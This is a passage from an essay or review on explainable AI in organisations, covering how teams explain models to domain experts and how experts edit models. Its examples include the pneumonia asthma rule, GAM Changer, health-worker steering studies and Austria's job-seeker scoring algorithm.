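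The consultant spent two to three days on three slides about precision and recall. For a model that looks for matching records, precision is the share of its matches that are correct, and recall is the share of all true matches that it finds. The slides helped the other team understand the terms better, but the team still could not see what they meant for the business.

This client team's expectations were also a problem, because its members were used to fixed rules. When they saw a piece of data that looked decisive, they thought it should always produce a match. When a round of work brought no improvement, the consultant had to convince them that machine learning proceeds by trial and error and that nothing had broken.

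Examples worked better if they came from a problem the client already cared about. One data scientist used the client's phrase, "near match", to explain how the code measured closeness, but he did not think the client understood how it combined the different elements. As with "risk" in the pneumonia example, a shared phrase can give people the impression that they agree.

Much of this effort went into explaining metrics and methods rather than individual predictions, so a better version of SHAP would not have saved the consultant those two or three days.

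Piorkowski and colleagues observe that the AI developers greatly influenced other teams' decisions, because often nobody else in the room could explain the model. One data scientist wanted his presentation to update managers and, if possible, excite them. The audience could not easily separate the explanation from the persuasion. Information also travelled from domain experts to data scientists through consultants, which Piorkowski and colleagues compare to a game of telephone. The researchers spoke to only four people, all at the first author's company, and to nobody who had been an audience for the presentations.

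Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Who needs to know what, when?*, cover more people in less depth. In 2019 they interviewed 30 employees of a large technology and consulting company, which they call TechCorp. All had worked on AI for text and had explained such systems to somebody else, using slide decks, scientific papers, dashboards and visualisation tools. The questions changed in the course of a project:

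| Stage | Who asks | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Developers and researchers | What the model has learned from the text, and what to change |
| Showing the client a first version | The client's domain experts and lawyers | Whether the training data resemble the client's own; whether the model meets privacy rules |
| Daily use | Business users and the staff who maintain the model | Why a result was not what they expected, and what they can do about it |

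One researcher who worked with doctors began by showing them a diagram of the model and some equations. After a few weeks, the team showed them only examples and a general description.

A product manager in finance had a similar experience with a LIME chart. Business users found it confusing because its percentages did not add up to the model's stated confidence, and they asked for a short text instead. LIME does not guarantee that these percentages add up to the prediction, so the users had noticed a real property of the method. The text was easier to read, but they could not have noticed the mismatch from it.

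Users also wanted explanations they could act on. Clients would ask one data scientist whether they could change an input in their business, and if not, how it helped to know about it. Her example was the number of dependents on a loan application.

Some explanations failed because the people involved changed. At one client, a specialist in running machine-learning systems looked after the model until the job passed to IT staff with little experience of AI. Any common ground the specialist had built with TechCorp would have had to be rebuilt. Within TechCorp, a designer working on the interface of a classification tool did not understand how the model worked and could not tell what the interface should show.

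In other cases, TechCorp's employees deliberately withheld explanations. Some worried about giving away the company's proprietary technology, and one strategist said of clients, "We never sit down and explain". Another project used posts on a workplace forum to predict how engaged employees were. A full explanation could have shown managers who had written what, so withholding it protected the employees. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not interview any clients or end users, so it is unclear how much clients knew about what they were not told.

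Breakdowns may also depend on who is in the team. Roy, Raghunandan and colleagues interviewed 15 data professionals from 14 workplaces for *How I Met Your Data Science Team* and found three arrangements. In "The Token", a single data scientist works among domain experts and knows enough about both fields to act as an "intellectual bridge". In "The Coven", data scientists work with one another and leave contact with domain experts to their managers. In "The Two Cities", the team has both groups but nobody who bridges them, and people in these teams reported the most friction.

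All of them adapted their materials to the audience. One data scientist showed her closest colleagues computational notebooks, which combine code, results and text, but had to use PowerPoint whenever the director attended. Another emailed files to earth scientists who disliked fetching them from a code repository.

Bridges plausibly help, but this evidence is weak. Only two interviewees worked in a Token team, and both were judging their own communication. The three in a Coven had little friction with domain experts because they rarely met any. Roy and colleagues interviewed only one person per team, always a data scientist, so a domain expert in a team reported to communicate smoothly might have described the communication differently.

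### A training manual that changed the model

A team at Google found out what its users needed by trying to write instructions for them. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes an assistant that helps pathologists grade prostate cancer by marking its predictions on images of tissue. Before using it, pathologists would read a slide deck about what it could and could not do. The team had learned from earlier interviews what pathologists wanted to know, but could not answer many of their questions.

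The pathologists wanted to know when to rely on the assistant. They could not judge this from precision and recall, partly because they did not know how the model's mistakes compared with their own. The engineers had already begun to compare the model with general pathologists, and found it particularly good at distinguishing the lowest grade group from the next one up. The team therefore advised pathologists who hesitate between the two to think carefully if the assistant chooses the lower, because people tend to grade such cases too high.

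The pathologists also asked how the model performed on difficult material such as crushed tissue. Nobody knew, because the experts who labelled the training images had recorded only the cancer grade. More labels would have taken a lot of expert time, so the team collected them only later, when the model had almost stopped improving and the engineers wanted to find out where it went wrong. The new labels improved the model and also let the team answer the pathologists' question. This work can't be credited entirely to the manual, since the pathologists' request had not been enough to get it done.

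The model made some mistakes that no pathologist would make, such as calling half of a single gland cancerous and the other half healthy. Different engineers knew about different mistakes, and nobody had collected them until someone had to write them down for the slides.

The pathologists' reactions also led the engineers to adjust the model to miss fewer tumours. The pathologists minded missed tumours much more than false alarms, because they could check a false alarm but might never look at an area the assistant hadn't flagged. Only the pathologists had a say in this trade-off, although it also affects patients.

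The team then drew up a list of questions so that engineers on other projects could write similar materials. When asked what inputs a model used, one engineer answered "images and metadata". The team changed the question to ask which inputs a doctor would normally consider but the model did not receive, and the engineer mentioned how the disease had progressed. The new question led to a better answer by making the engineer think about the doctor's work, without requiring a new explanation method.

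Cai and colleagues call the materials both a boundary object and a boundary negotiating artefact. The second term fits better because the team used the materials to work out what the model should do.

Twenty pathologists then tried the assistant in a study, and 17 answered questions about the materials afterwards. Nine of the 17 mentioned the advice about the two lowest grade groups. With the assistant, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without it, the figures were 71% and 69%, a difference that could easily be chance.

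Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and do not claim that the advice caused the improvement. The similar scores without the assistant suggest that the nine were not simply better pathologists. But they may have remembered the advice because they paid more attention to the assistant in general. The changes to the model are stronger evidence that explaining can improve development, although the team was reporting on its own work.

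### Practice since 2023

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. They find that companies have made responsible AI work more routine and have begun to involve domain experts and end users, though often with friction. Most of the studies (106) used interviews, while only three observed people at work through contextual inquiry and two ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know much more about what practitioners say about explanations than about how explanations affect a team's decisions.

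Many practitioners still say that their tools are not good enough. Between December 2023 and September 2024, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on AI for language (*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, 2025). Eleven of them (73%) said that the explanation methods they used, most commonly SHAP and LIME, did not meet their goals. This percentage is not a reliable estimate for the industry, because the sample was small and included academics, and most of the 94 experts the researchers contacted did not take part.

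Interviewees complained that explanations that made sense to them could be unclear to project partners and clients. The reverse also happened, when an engineer without medical training could not interpret an explanation of a model that processed medical texts. Interviewees had no agreed way to judge whether an explanation was good, and their usual methods were not feasible for large language models. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), a study of 18 practitioners at a large technology company, found that people working on quite different text tasks had nearly identical problems with interpretability, so the choice of task probably doesn't cause them.

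Language models can also write explanations, which gives teams far more text to check. For *ExCritique* (2026), researchers asked nine practitioners and academics how they evaluate such explanations. Three had never had to do this directly and drew on experience with similar tasks, such as judging translations or summaries.

*Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research needs firmer foundations, includes a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners, about a fifth of them from industry. None of the 18 who used models that people can read directly reported a numerical test of whether their explanations were correct, and some compared them with expert knowledge instead. Such models have less need for faithfulness tests, but comparison with expert knowledge tests whether the model makes sense, and the asthma score would have failed that test even though it would have passed one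 for faithfulness.

Some teams do not agree on what they are trying to build. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked eight engineers and researchers at the vehicle manufacturer Daimler Truck to think aloud while writing requirements for explaining a driver-assistance feature. The participants had different ideas of what an explanation was, depending on their background and role. In brainstorming sessions they drifted towards familiar subjects such as performance and safety, and they then struggled to write testable requirements. When checking the requirements, they often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether the explanations would help anyone understand the system or make a decision.

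These are early results from an exercise at one company, and no truck drivers took part. Teams can avoid some of the vagueness that Habiba and colleagues describe. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) quotes a 2019 definition by Köhl and colleagues, under which a requirement must name the system, the group it must be explainable to, the context, and the aspect that needs explaining. For example, a hospital could require that the doctor on duty be able to understand, at admission, why the pneumonia model puts a patient below the threshold. The team would then know whom to test the explanation on and when, though it would still have to decide how well the doctor needs to understand it.

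*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) describes a study in which the researcher Cools conducted 22 interviews at the BBC, mostly with technical staff. The broadcaster had included explainability in its policies and AI principles, but its teams interpreted and applied it in different ways.

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats explaining as a job for an organisation, in which several people combine their expertise and a human intermediary passes the explanation on to those affected. These people therefore take part in the process, but only after everyone else has finished discussing the explanation.

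## How a domain expert's reading of an explanation changes a model

In most of the company studies, people used explanations to discuss a model. Some teams also use them to change it. Researchers call this model steering: changing a model's data, features (its inputs) or parameters in response to what an explanation shows. The work usually goes round in a loop:

1. A data scientist trains a model and shows a domain expert an explanation of it.
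2. Someone notices a relation that makes no sense.
3. The team works out where the relation came from.
4. Someone changes the training data, the inputs, the constraints on the model or the model itself.
5. The team tests the new model and explains it again.

The right change depends on why asthma has a minus sign in the model. If the sign came from a coding error, the hospital should correct its records. If it came from good treatment, the records are accurate, and the problem is how the hospital plans to use them.

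### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, the pneumonia researchers trained several kinds of model. Neural networks were the most accurate, but nobody could read what they had learned. On one set of records, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive model. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.)

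The team was also training a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One night it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule seemed odd even without medical training, and that the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. In the real project, then, the data scientists noticed the problem and the doctors explained it.

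The doctors thought the pattern was probably genuine. People with asthma were likely to receive intensive care, and the doctors pointed out that they probably also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. Fast, aggressive care worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

This was an informed guess, which a team could check by comparing how soon patients with and without asthma arrived and how many went to intensive care. These details affect how to repair the model, because asthma patients sent home would lose intensive care but would still have sought help early. Their risk at home might therefore be lower than the doctors feared.

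The neural networks had almost certainly also learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers knew several ways to correct this, but as Caruana and colleagues explain, they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers therefore used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing the asthma weight to zero or a positive number.

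Their worry proved justified two decades later, when Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on records of 14,199 patients. The model gave lower risk scores for asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Nobody had recognised the last two patterns in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these had the same cause as the asthma pattern, but wanted someone to investigate before the team removed or edited either term.

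### Changing the asthma score

In the invented example, the elderly patient has a baseline of −2.0, an age score of +0.8 and an asthma score of −0.6. Suppose the team accepts the doctor's objection and changes the asthma score to +0.4. The total is then −2.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 = −0.8, which gives a predicted risk of 1 / (1 + e^0.8), or about 31%.

| Asthma score | Total | Predicted risk | Decision at a 20% threshold |
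|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 (original) | −1.8 | about 14% | Send home |
| 0 (no effect) | −1.2 | about 23% | Admit |
| +0.4 (edited) | −0.8 | about 31% | Admit |

The edit adds 1.0 to the predicted log-odds of death for every patient with asthma, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A young patient with asthma whose other scores came to −4.0 would see their predicted risk rise from 1.0% to 2.7% and would still go home.

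The +0.4 does not come from the data. If nearly all the asthma patients in the records received intensive care, the records contain very little about what happens without it. A doctor can be fairly confident that the score should not be negative, but has much less basis for choosing +0.4 over +0.2 or +0.7.

Despite this uncertainty, changing the score to zero or to +0.4 leads to the same decision for this patient. The decisions differ only for asthma patients whose risk without the asthma term is between about 14% and 20%. The team could look up past patients in that range and ask the doctor which of them should have been admitted, which is a much easier question than how many log-odds asthma should add.

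Raising the score for asthma patients alone also raises the model's average prediction. If one patient in ten had asthma, the average log-odds would rise by 0.1. Lowering the baseline to compensate would slightly reduce the predicted risk of everyone without asthma. A team can delete a whole term without shifting the average prediction, because the scores in each term average zero.

### How a sound edit can lower accuracy

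Suppose the hospital has records of 100 patients just like this one, 14 of whom died. The original model predicted 14 deaths and the edited model predicts 31, so the edit made the model worse on past data. Testing on records held back from training would give the same result, because those patients received the same treatment. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that a model scores better on the test set if it learns that asthma lowers risk.

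But the hospital wants to know what would happen if it sent the patient home, and the 14% no longer applies if the patient doesn't receive intensive care.

Caruana contrasts the hospital with an insurance company estimating how much money to set aside for its customers' healthcare. The insurer should keep the original score because it wants to predict what will happen under the usual treatment. The same model can therefore be right for the insurer and dangerous for the hospital. Accuracy figures don't capture this difference, so someone has to ask what the prediction is for.

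A direct test would require sending some asthma patients home at random and counting the deaths. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing people's care to get cleaner data is usually unethical. The team therefore has to rely largely on the doctors' account of the cause.

This makes it easy to defend a bad edit, since anyone whose change lowers accuracy can say the data were misleading. I think the best protection is to ask the expert to predict where accuracy will fall. If the doctors are right about asthma, the edited model should overestimate deaths among asthma patients who went to intensive care, and be more accurate than the original model for those who received ordinary care. This check is imperfect, because the patients who received ordinary care were probably less ill to begin with. But if the edited model were no more accurate for them, the team would have a reason to doubt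 the doctors' explanation.

### Why deleting the input may not help

Removing asthma from the model and retraining it may not solve the problem, because other inputs are correlated with asthma. For example, the pneumonia records also include whether a patient was wheezing. If many wheezing patients had asthma and received the same fast care, the new model can learn that wheezing lowers risk.

Suppose the retrained model gives wheezing a score of −0.3. The elderly patient, who is wheezing, now has a total of −2.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = −1.5 and a risk of about 18%, so the hospital still sends them home. Patients who wheeze for some other reason also get a lower total, although they may never have received the extra care. The team no longer has an asthma score to look at, so the problem is harder to see.

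The repairs below include those Caruana and colleagues mention, as well as the kind of constraint Hong and colleagues found at an internet company.

| Repair | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Retrain without the asthma patients | The model has learned nothing about people with asthma |
| Remove the asthma input and retrain | Related inputs can carry the old pattern |
| Relabel the asthma patients as deaths and retrain | The data now treat receiving intensive care as dying |
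| Forbid a negative asthma score and retrain | Related inputs can carry the old pattern |
| Train with the asthma input, then edit its score | Someone has to choose the new score |

Caruana recommends keeping such inputs during training and editing the model afterwards, and gives the same advice for race and gender. The asthma term can then absorb much of the effect of the special treatment, and the team can correct it in one place. Some of the effect will remain in related terms, so the doctors need to check those too. For example, a patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease would still get a lower risk from the lung disease term after the team had corrected the asthma term.

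### Editing a model by hand

GAM Changer is a tool for making such edits without writing code. It is named after the generalised additive model (GAM), the type of model in the pneumonia example. Wang, Kale and colleagues, including Caruana, developed it with physicians and data scientists and described it in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022).

The user sees a graph of the scores for one input, such as age, and selects a stretch of it. They can drag the scores up or down, set them to zero, draw a straight line across a bump, or make the scores rise steadily with as little change as possible. The program then recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected stretch, or for a chosen group such as women. It also lists how the affected patients differ from the rest. Users can undo any edit and record their reasons for it, and they must confirm every edit before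 saving the model.

For the pneumonia model, a machine-learning researcher made the edits during a video call with a physician and two other researchers. They set the asthma effect to zero. Wang and colleagues call this conservative because the score arguably should be positive.

The group also found that predicted risk fell sharply for patients over 100. There were very few such patients, so the drop could have been due to chance, or people who live that long might be unusually tough. The physicians on the team did not want to risk denying care to very old people without good evidence, so the group gave these patients the same score as slightly younger ones. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two patients in the sample of 5,000. The tool also showed that the edit affected 28 patients, a disproportionate number of them women.

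Another, more debatable edit smoothed out a sudden rise in risk between the ages of 86 and 87, so that slightly younger patients would not miss out on care. Caruana and colleagues had wondered whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently, and Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects. If the jump came from worse treatment of the very old, smoothing it might improve admissions but would also remove evidence of a problem the hospital ought to investigate.

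A physician on the team also edited a model that predicts whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis, using records of 26,564 children. The predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip, worried that it would make these children look healthier than they were. Thinking of a child who might die after such a dip lowered their predicted risk, the physician said, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

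Other edits needed more restraint. The graph for breathing rate had small bumps where risk should only have increased. A straight line would have removed them, but also a flat section that made medical sense, because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe somewhat fast without having sepsis. The team instead chose the tool that made the scores rise steadily and left most of the flat section alone.

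The physician raised the score for very low blood pressure, even though many of those readings were probably errors, because missing a child with sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that they might do the opposite with a model for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. Such edits depend on values as well as medical knowledge, so people cannot decide on them from a graph alone.

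These cases show that doctors and data scientists can edit a model together, but they are weak evidence that patients benefit. The team checked its edits to both models on a sample of the training data. It planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and study the results there over time.

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. All seven gave it the top score for enjoyment, but they agreed less about what to do with it. The model predicted a lower chance of repayment for people with almost no debt, and one suggested task was to raise that prediction. Five of the seven thought the original pattern made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing.

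Two of those five raised the score anyway. One expected other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, to account for inexperience, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third was uncomfortable changing the score without asking a finance expert. A fourth kept the pattern and only smoothed small bumps. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The tool keeps a dated record of every edit, with any reasons people write down, but it cannot stop them from adding a prejudice to the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call for guidelines on editing.

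### Letting health workers change the training data

Many models have no graphs that a doctor could redraw, but a doctor can still steer them by changing the data and retraining them. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets health workers do this with a model that predicts diabetes. The data were eight measurements from each of 768 Pima women. Users could leave out an input, set upper and lower limits on its values, or accept automatic corrections for problems such as outliers. The system then retrained the model and updated the explanations.

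Seventy health workers each used one of three dashboards. The first explained the training data, with graphs of each input and a score for data quality. The second explained the model, with decision rules and a SHAP ranking of the inputs. The third included everything. Participants had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy above its starting 80%, and 88.8% of the 18 people with the full dashboard succeeded. That group did significantly better than the other two but found the task more demanding.

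Bhattacharya and colleagues report that, in the other two groups, 59.25% of those who saw data explanations improved the model, compared with 40% of those who saw model explanations. These percentages don't match the group sizes, but they would if they were swapped, because 59.25% is 16 of the 27 people who saw model explanations and 40% is 10 of the 25 who saw data explanations. The difference was not statistically significant in any case, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer data explanations to model explanations.

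The full dashboard's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned 92 people to the groups and excluded 22 who did not finish the tasks or the questionnaire. An even split would have put about 30 people in each group, so the full dashboard may have lost the most participants, perhaps because it took the most work. The study also had no group without explanations. Participants saw the new accuracy after each attempt and could return to their best version, so some may have succeeded by trial and error.

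In interviews with 30 other health workers, many found the ranking of inputs of little use because they already had their own views about which measurements matter for diabetes. They learned something new from the graphs of the data. One participant saw an implausible number of zeros and concluded that "maybe it's not the patients" but something wrong in the system. Caruana and colleagues had found a similar problem in the pneumonia data, where 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

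Six of the ten interviewees who saw only model explanations feared making the model worse. Some suggested that health workers make changes as a group, or that one person propose a change and a panel approve it.

A later experiment tested how much control to give people. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, randomly assigned 74 health workers to two groups of 37. Both groups saw the full dashboard, but one could change the data by hand, while the other could only choose from the automatic corrections. After ten minutes, 84% of the manual group had raised the model's accuracy, compared with 67% of the automatic group.

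Manual control therefore helped on average, but it also gave people more ways to make the model worse. About 70% of the manual group's attempts improved on the original model, compared with about 50% of the automatic group's. Some participants in the manual group became sceptical when their changes lowered the model's accuracy, and one participant thought it too risky to let people change medical data directly. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of control, letting people undo changes, and having other experts and data scientists check them. They also warn that experts could introduce new biases or fit the model too closely to the data at hand.

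This is a fair comparison of manual and automatic control. It does not test whether health workers do better than data scientists, or whether explanations help, because both groups had the same explanations.

In a third system, health workers guided the creation of synthetic patient records. Data scientists sometimes add such records when a dataset has few people from a certain group, because the model may perform badly for that group. But the software that generates the records can produce impossible patients, such as someone with severe obesity and a body mass index below 18, which is underweight. In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025) let 35 health workers choose which groups needed more records, set limits on the values, and edit or delete the results before retraining the model.

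To find the gaps, the system divided the size of each group by the size of the largest group. If a dataset had 500 mild cases of a disease, 250 severe ones and 150 moderate ones, the moderate cases would score 150 / 500, or 0.3. The system also set a minimum number of records for each group. If the minimum was 200, the moderate cases would need at least 50 more.

Of the 35 participants, 24 improved a diabetes model that started at 93% accuracy, by an average of 2.1%, and none made it worse. The researchers also ran an automatic search that chose synthetic records without expert advice, and it reached 93.8%. This suggests that the experts added something, but the search was a weak baseline. Bhattacharya and colleagues themselves call it naive, and its purpose was to fill gaps in the data, not to raise accuracy. Participants could also try again if they disliked a result, which helps to explain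 why none finished with a worse model.

Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024), in *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI*, support the approach with evidence from 174 health workers. These appear to be the same 70, 30 and 74 people who took part in the diabetes dashboard studies, rather than additional participants.

A more basic limitation of all these experiments is that they judge the experts mainly by accuracy on existing records. By that measure, a doctor who corrected the asthma score would have failed. An expert can also raise accuracy without making the model more useful. For example, the first system lets users exclude patients over 80, and a model trained without them might score better but be no use to an 82-year-old. To find out whether experts make models safer, researchers would have to plant a fault like the asthma pattern, give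 only some of the experts an explanation, and count how many find the fault and repair it without creating another.

### Following the data scientist's work

A chart of a finished model leaves out the data scientist's earlier work on the data, such as filling in missing values. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Domain Expert Inclusion* (Shih, Mohanty and colleagues, 2024) describes CellSync, a system designed to let domain experts follow this work as it happens.

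Data scientists often work in a computational notebook, which they divide into short blocks of code called cells. Whenever they run a cell that changes the data, CellSync adds a card to a web page for the domain expert. On the card, a language model briefly summarises the code in plain words. Below the summary, a nine-by-nine grid shows part of the data, chosen to include as many of the changes as possible. Changed entries are blue and show the old and new values, new columns are purple, and deleted rows and columns are red. The expert can also open a graph of any column, search the data in ordinary language and send the data scientist a comment.

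Shih and colleagues tested CellSync with ten pairs, each made up of a data scientist and an expert in education or public health. The education pairs predicted students' writing scores, and the public health pairs predicted which patients would die after going to hospital with a reaction to a Covid vaccine. Each dataset had 600 rows and 12 columns. The members of each pair worked in separate video calls so that they would have to communicate through the system.

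Some patients had no region in their records. Public health experts objected to filling these gaps with the most frequent value, a common solution, because healthcare differs between regions of the United States. Suppose that 240 of the 600 patients came from the South, the most common region, and that 60 had no region recorded. Filling the gaps would give the South 300 patients, up to a fifth of whom might live elsewhere. The model could then learn a misleading death rate for the South and miss a problem in another region.

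The data scientists replied that a model needs data it can use, and the pairs discussed how to balance the two. One option is to label the missing values "unknown", as the domain expert suggests in a fictional example that Shih and colleagues use to introduce the system. This is more honest, but a model can also learn from the label. Caruana and colleagues found that their pneumonia model assigned a lower risk to patients without a result for one blood test, probably because doctors don't usually order it for people who look healthy. If "unknown" predicted death, the pair would have to find out why those records had no region.

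The experts generally said that the summaries and grids helped them understand what the data scientist was doing. One used the graphs to make recommendations without having to ask for basic statistics. Most also found the system hard to learn, which is not surprising given its many features and a session of only two hours.

Shih and colleagues describe this as a controlled study, but every pair used CellSync, so the study cannot show whether the experts would have raised the same objections with only a chat window or a shared notebook. A public health expert probably does not need a coloured grid to object to invented regions, but must know that someone is inventing them. Shih and colleagues do not report whether the discussions led to better models, and they acknowledge that the short sessions left little time for revisions.

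The summaries can also be wrong. According to one published example, the test set contains the same data as the training set plus the writing scores. That is almost certainly a mistake, because the data is split so that the model can be tested on students it has not seen. An expert who believed the summary could wrongly accuse the data scientist of a serious error. CellSync used an early OpenAI model, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the expert would still depend on the data scientist to catch them.

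### Earlier and later corrections

Experts can also contribute before a team trains its model. In *Integrating Human Knowledge for Explainable AI*, Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025) had experts use interactive charts to help turn raw data into more meaningful inputs. They tried this on predicting Covid-19 rates and classifying ship movements.

Cappuccio and colleagues also used expert knowledge to improve the explanations. LIME tests a model on artificial cases, and if these are impossible, such as a ship that crosses a harbour in a second, the explanation may describe how the model handles unrealistic data. They therefore built knowledge of the field into the software that generates the cases, and explored whether language models could help experts write that software.

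They report more realistic artificial cases and models that agreed better with the experts' reasoning. The more realistic cases are a clear gain, but the agreement is harder to judge because a model can agree with an expert who is wrong, and its explanation will then give nobody a reason to object.

Corrections can also come from people who already use a system. In *An Explainable AI User Interface for Facilitating Collaboration*, Shi, Savur and colleagues describe a prototype interface from Intel Labs for software that guides technicians through manufacturing tasks. The software combines models that recognise what the technician is doing and saying and predict the next step. The interface shows each model's output and uncertainty, which spoken words mattered most, and where the models disagree. Technicians can report mistakes in a dialogue, and AI researchers can use the reports to adjust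 the models.

Shi and colleagues interviewed two domain experts and three AI researchers about a simulated version, in which a hidden person stood in for the software. Both experts had used the guidance system for several months. They found the new display hard to understand but still spotted mistakes in it. One asked why the system had detected one item when they were clearly holding another.

The experts also pointed out that the system's description of the task was too narrow, since there were other acceptable ways to do it. An AI researcher who did not know this might label a valid method as an error and train the model to do the same. The experts struggled to read the display, but it was still useful because they knew the work well enough to see that a prediction was wrong. Both said they would happily keep giving feedback. Nobody retrained a model during the study, so their corrections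 were not applied.

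## Bringing in the people a system decides about

A job-seeker given a low score by an algorithm knows things that the experts correcting a model may not, such as the reason for a year out of work. But the job-seeker may not know that the score exists, what it is for or who chose to use it. The builders have known this from the start, so they rarely need it explained.

### What affected people ask

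*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) tested people's reactions to different styles of explanation and argued that affected people probably need different information than experts do. In *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues tried to find out what that information is by letting people ask for it.

Researchers recruited 24 people through a job agency and an apartment complex that mainly houses retirees. Each person considered either an algorithm that predicts employment or a health wristband for older people in care, and had to decide whether to adopt it. For 15 minutes, participants could ask anything they liked, and a researcher answered. For another 15 minutes, they also had a list of questions that earlier researchers had compiled from expert users.

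People who thought a system was risky asked about the intentions behind it. Those who saw little risk asked more about how it worked.

Schmude and colleagues analyse such questions using three "stances" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a job-seeker asks why they got a low score. A mechanical answer is that they worked for less than three-quarters of the past four years, which lowers the score. An answer about design is that the system groups people so that counsellors can recommend suitable support. An answer about intentions is that the agency wants its support budget to get more people into work. A SHAP chart gives only the mechanical answer, so it is least useful to the people who are most worried.

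Participants became more confident about their decisions after getting answers. They still struggled to find the information they needed and judge how well they understood it, and some tried to get someone else to understand it for them. A researcher was in the room to answer every question, which few job agencies could offer.

A clear statement of intentions does not establish that the system is justified. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) distinguish descriptive information, about what a system does, from normative information, about why it should do it. They cite earlier research in which people without technical training wanted to know about a system's context and purpose and the institution responsible for it. A chart can show that a model gives women lower scores than men, but the people affected also need to know who is responsible for defending that choice.

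### Scoring job-seekers in Austria

*Better Together?* is about an algorithm that a private company developed between 2015 and 2021 for Austria's public employment agency, the AMS, to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The algorithm is a logistic regression, like the model the pneumonia researchers chose in the 1990s. Its inputs are gender, age group, citizenship, education, health, occupation, the local job market, work history and, for women only, caring responsibilities.

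The system calculates two scores: a person's chance of finding three months' work within seven months, and their chance of finding six months' work within two years. It classes people as having high prospects if the first score is at least 66%, low prospects if the second is below 25%, and medium prospects otherwise. Counsellors would have used the scores to help decide on support, and could have overridden a score if they gave a reason.

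The agency hoped the system would bring more efficient consultations, more effective support and less arbitrary decisions. Critics warned that counsellors might rely on the scores too much or hesitate to overrule them. They also expected the system to discriminate against marginalised groups, who would have no way to contest it. The system never went into live use, and the project went on hold in 2021 after privacy objections.

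### Deciding alone or in a group

Schmude and colleagues asked 43 people without expertise in machine learning whether the agency should introduce this system. Thirty-one worked in eight focus groups and 12 worked alone. All first read a mock newspaper article with arguments from both sides.

They then received explanations as 36 questions, each with a short answer on its own sheet of paper. There were nine sheets each on the data, the details of the system, its use and its context. The context sheets covered matters such as the system's purpose and who was responsible for it. Participants began with four basic sheets and could request the rest. Context was the only category from which every group and every individual asked for more.

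To test their understanding, the researchers gave them the fictional case of Harald, a 49-year-old waiter with a knee problem. He had been out of work for long periods, had also had to care for his mother, and now wanted to retrain. Participants answered four multiple-choice questions:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Can Harald change the data stored about him, for example to correct it? | Yes |
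| Which group does the system put him in? | Low prospects |
| What support will he get? | Stabilising measures and closer supervision, not training |
| Can he appeal? | No |

The groups then had ten minutes to reach a joint decision on the system. Everyone also voted privately before and after working with the explanations. The averages below are calculated from the individual results that Schmude and colleagues published.

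| Participants | People | Average correct (of 4) | Private yes votes, before → after | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: retired volunteers | 4 | 1.3 | 1 → 4 | Yes |
| B: staff and volunteers of a civil society organisation | 4 | 2.3 | 3 → 0 | No |
| C: personnel counsellors and a job trainer | 3 | 1.3 | 0 → 1 | No |
| D: members of the public | 3 | 2.7 | 0 → 1 | No |
| E: job-seekers | 3 | 1.3 | 0 → 1 | No |
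| F: job-seekers | 5 | 1.6 | 4 → 3 | No |
| G: job counsellors and trainers | 4 | 2.3 | 2 → 1 | No |
| H: job counsellors and trainers | 5 | 4.0 | 0 → 0 | No |
| Individuals | 12 | 3.2 | 4 → 2 | – |

People working alone got 3.2 answers right on average, compared with 2.2 for people in groups. Random guessing would get about 1.7. All five members of Group H answered everything correctly, while people in the other seven groups averaged 1.8, barely better than chance.

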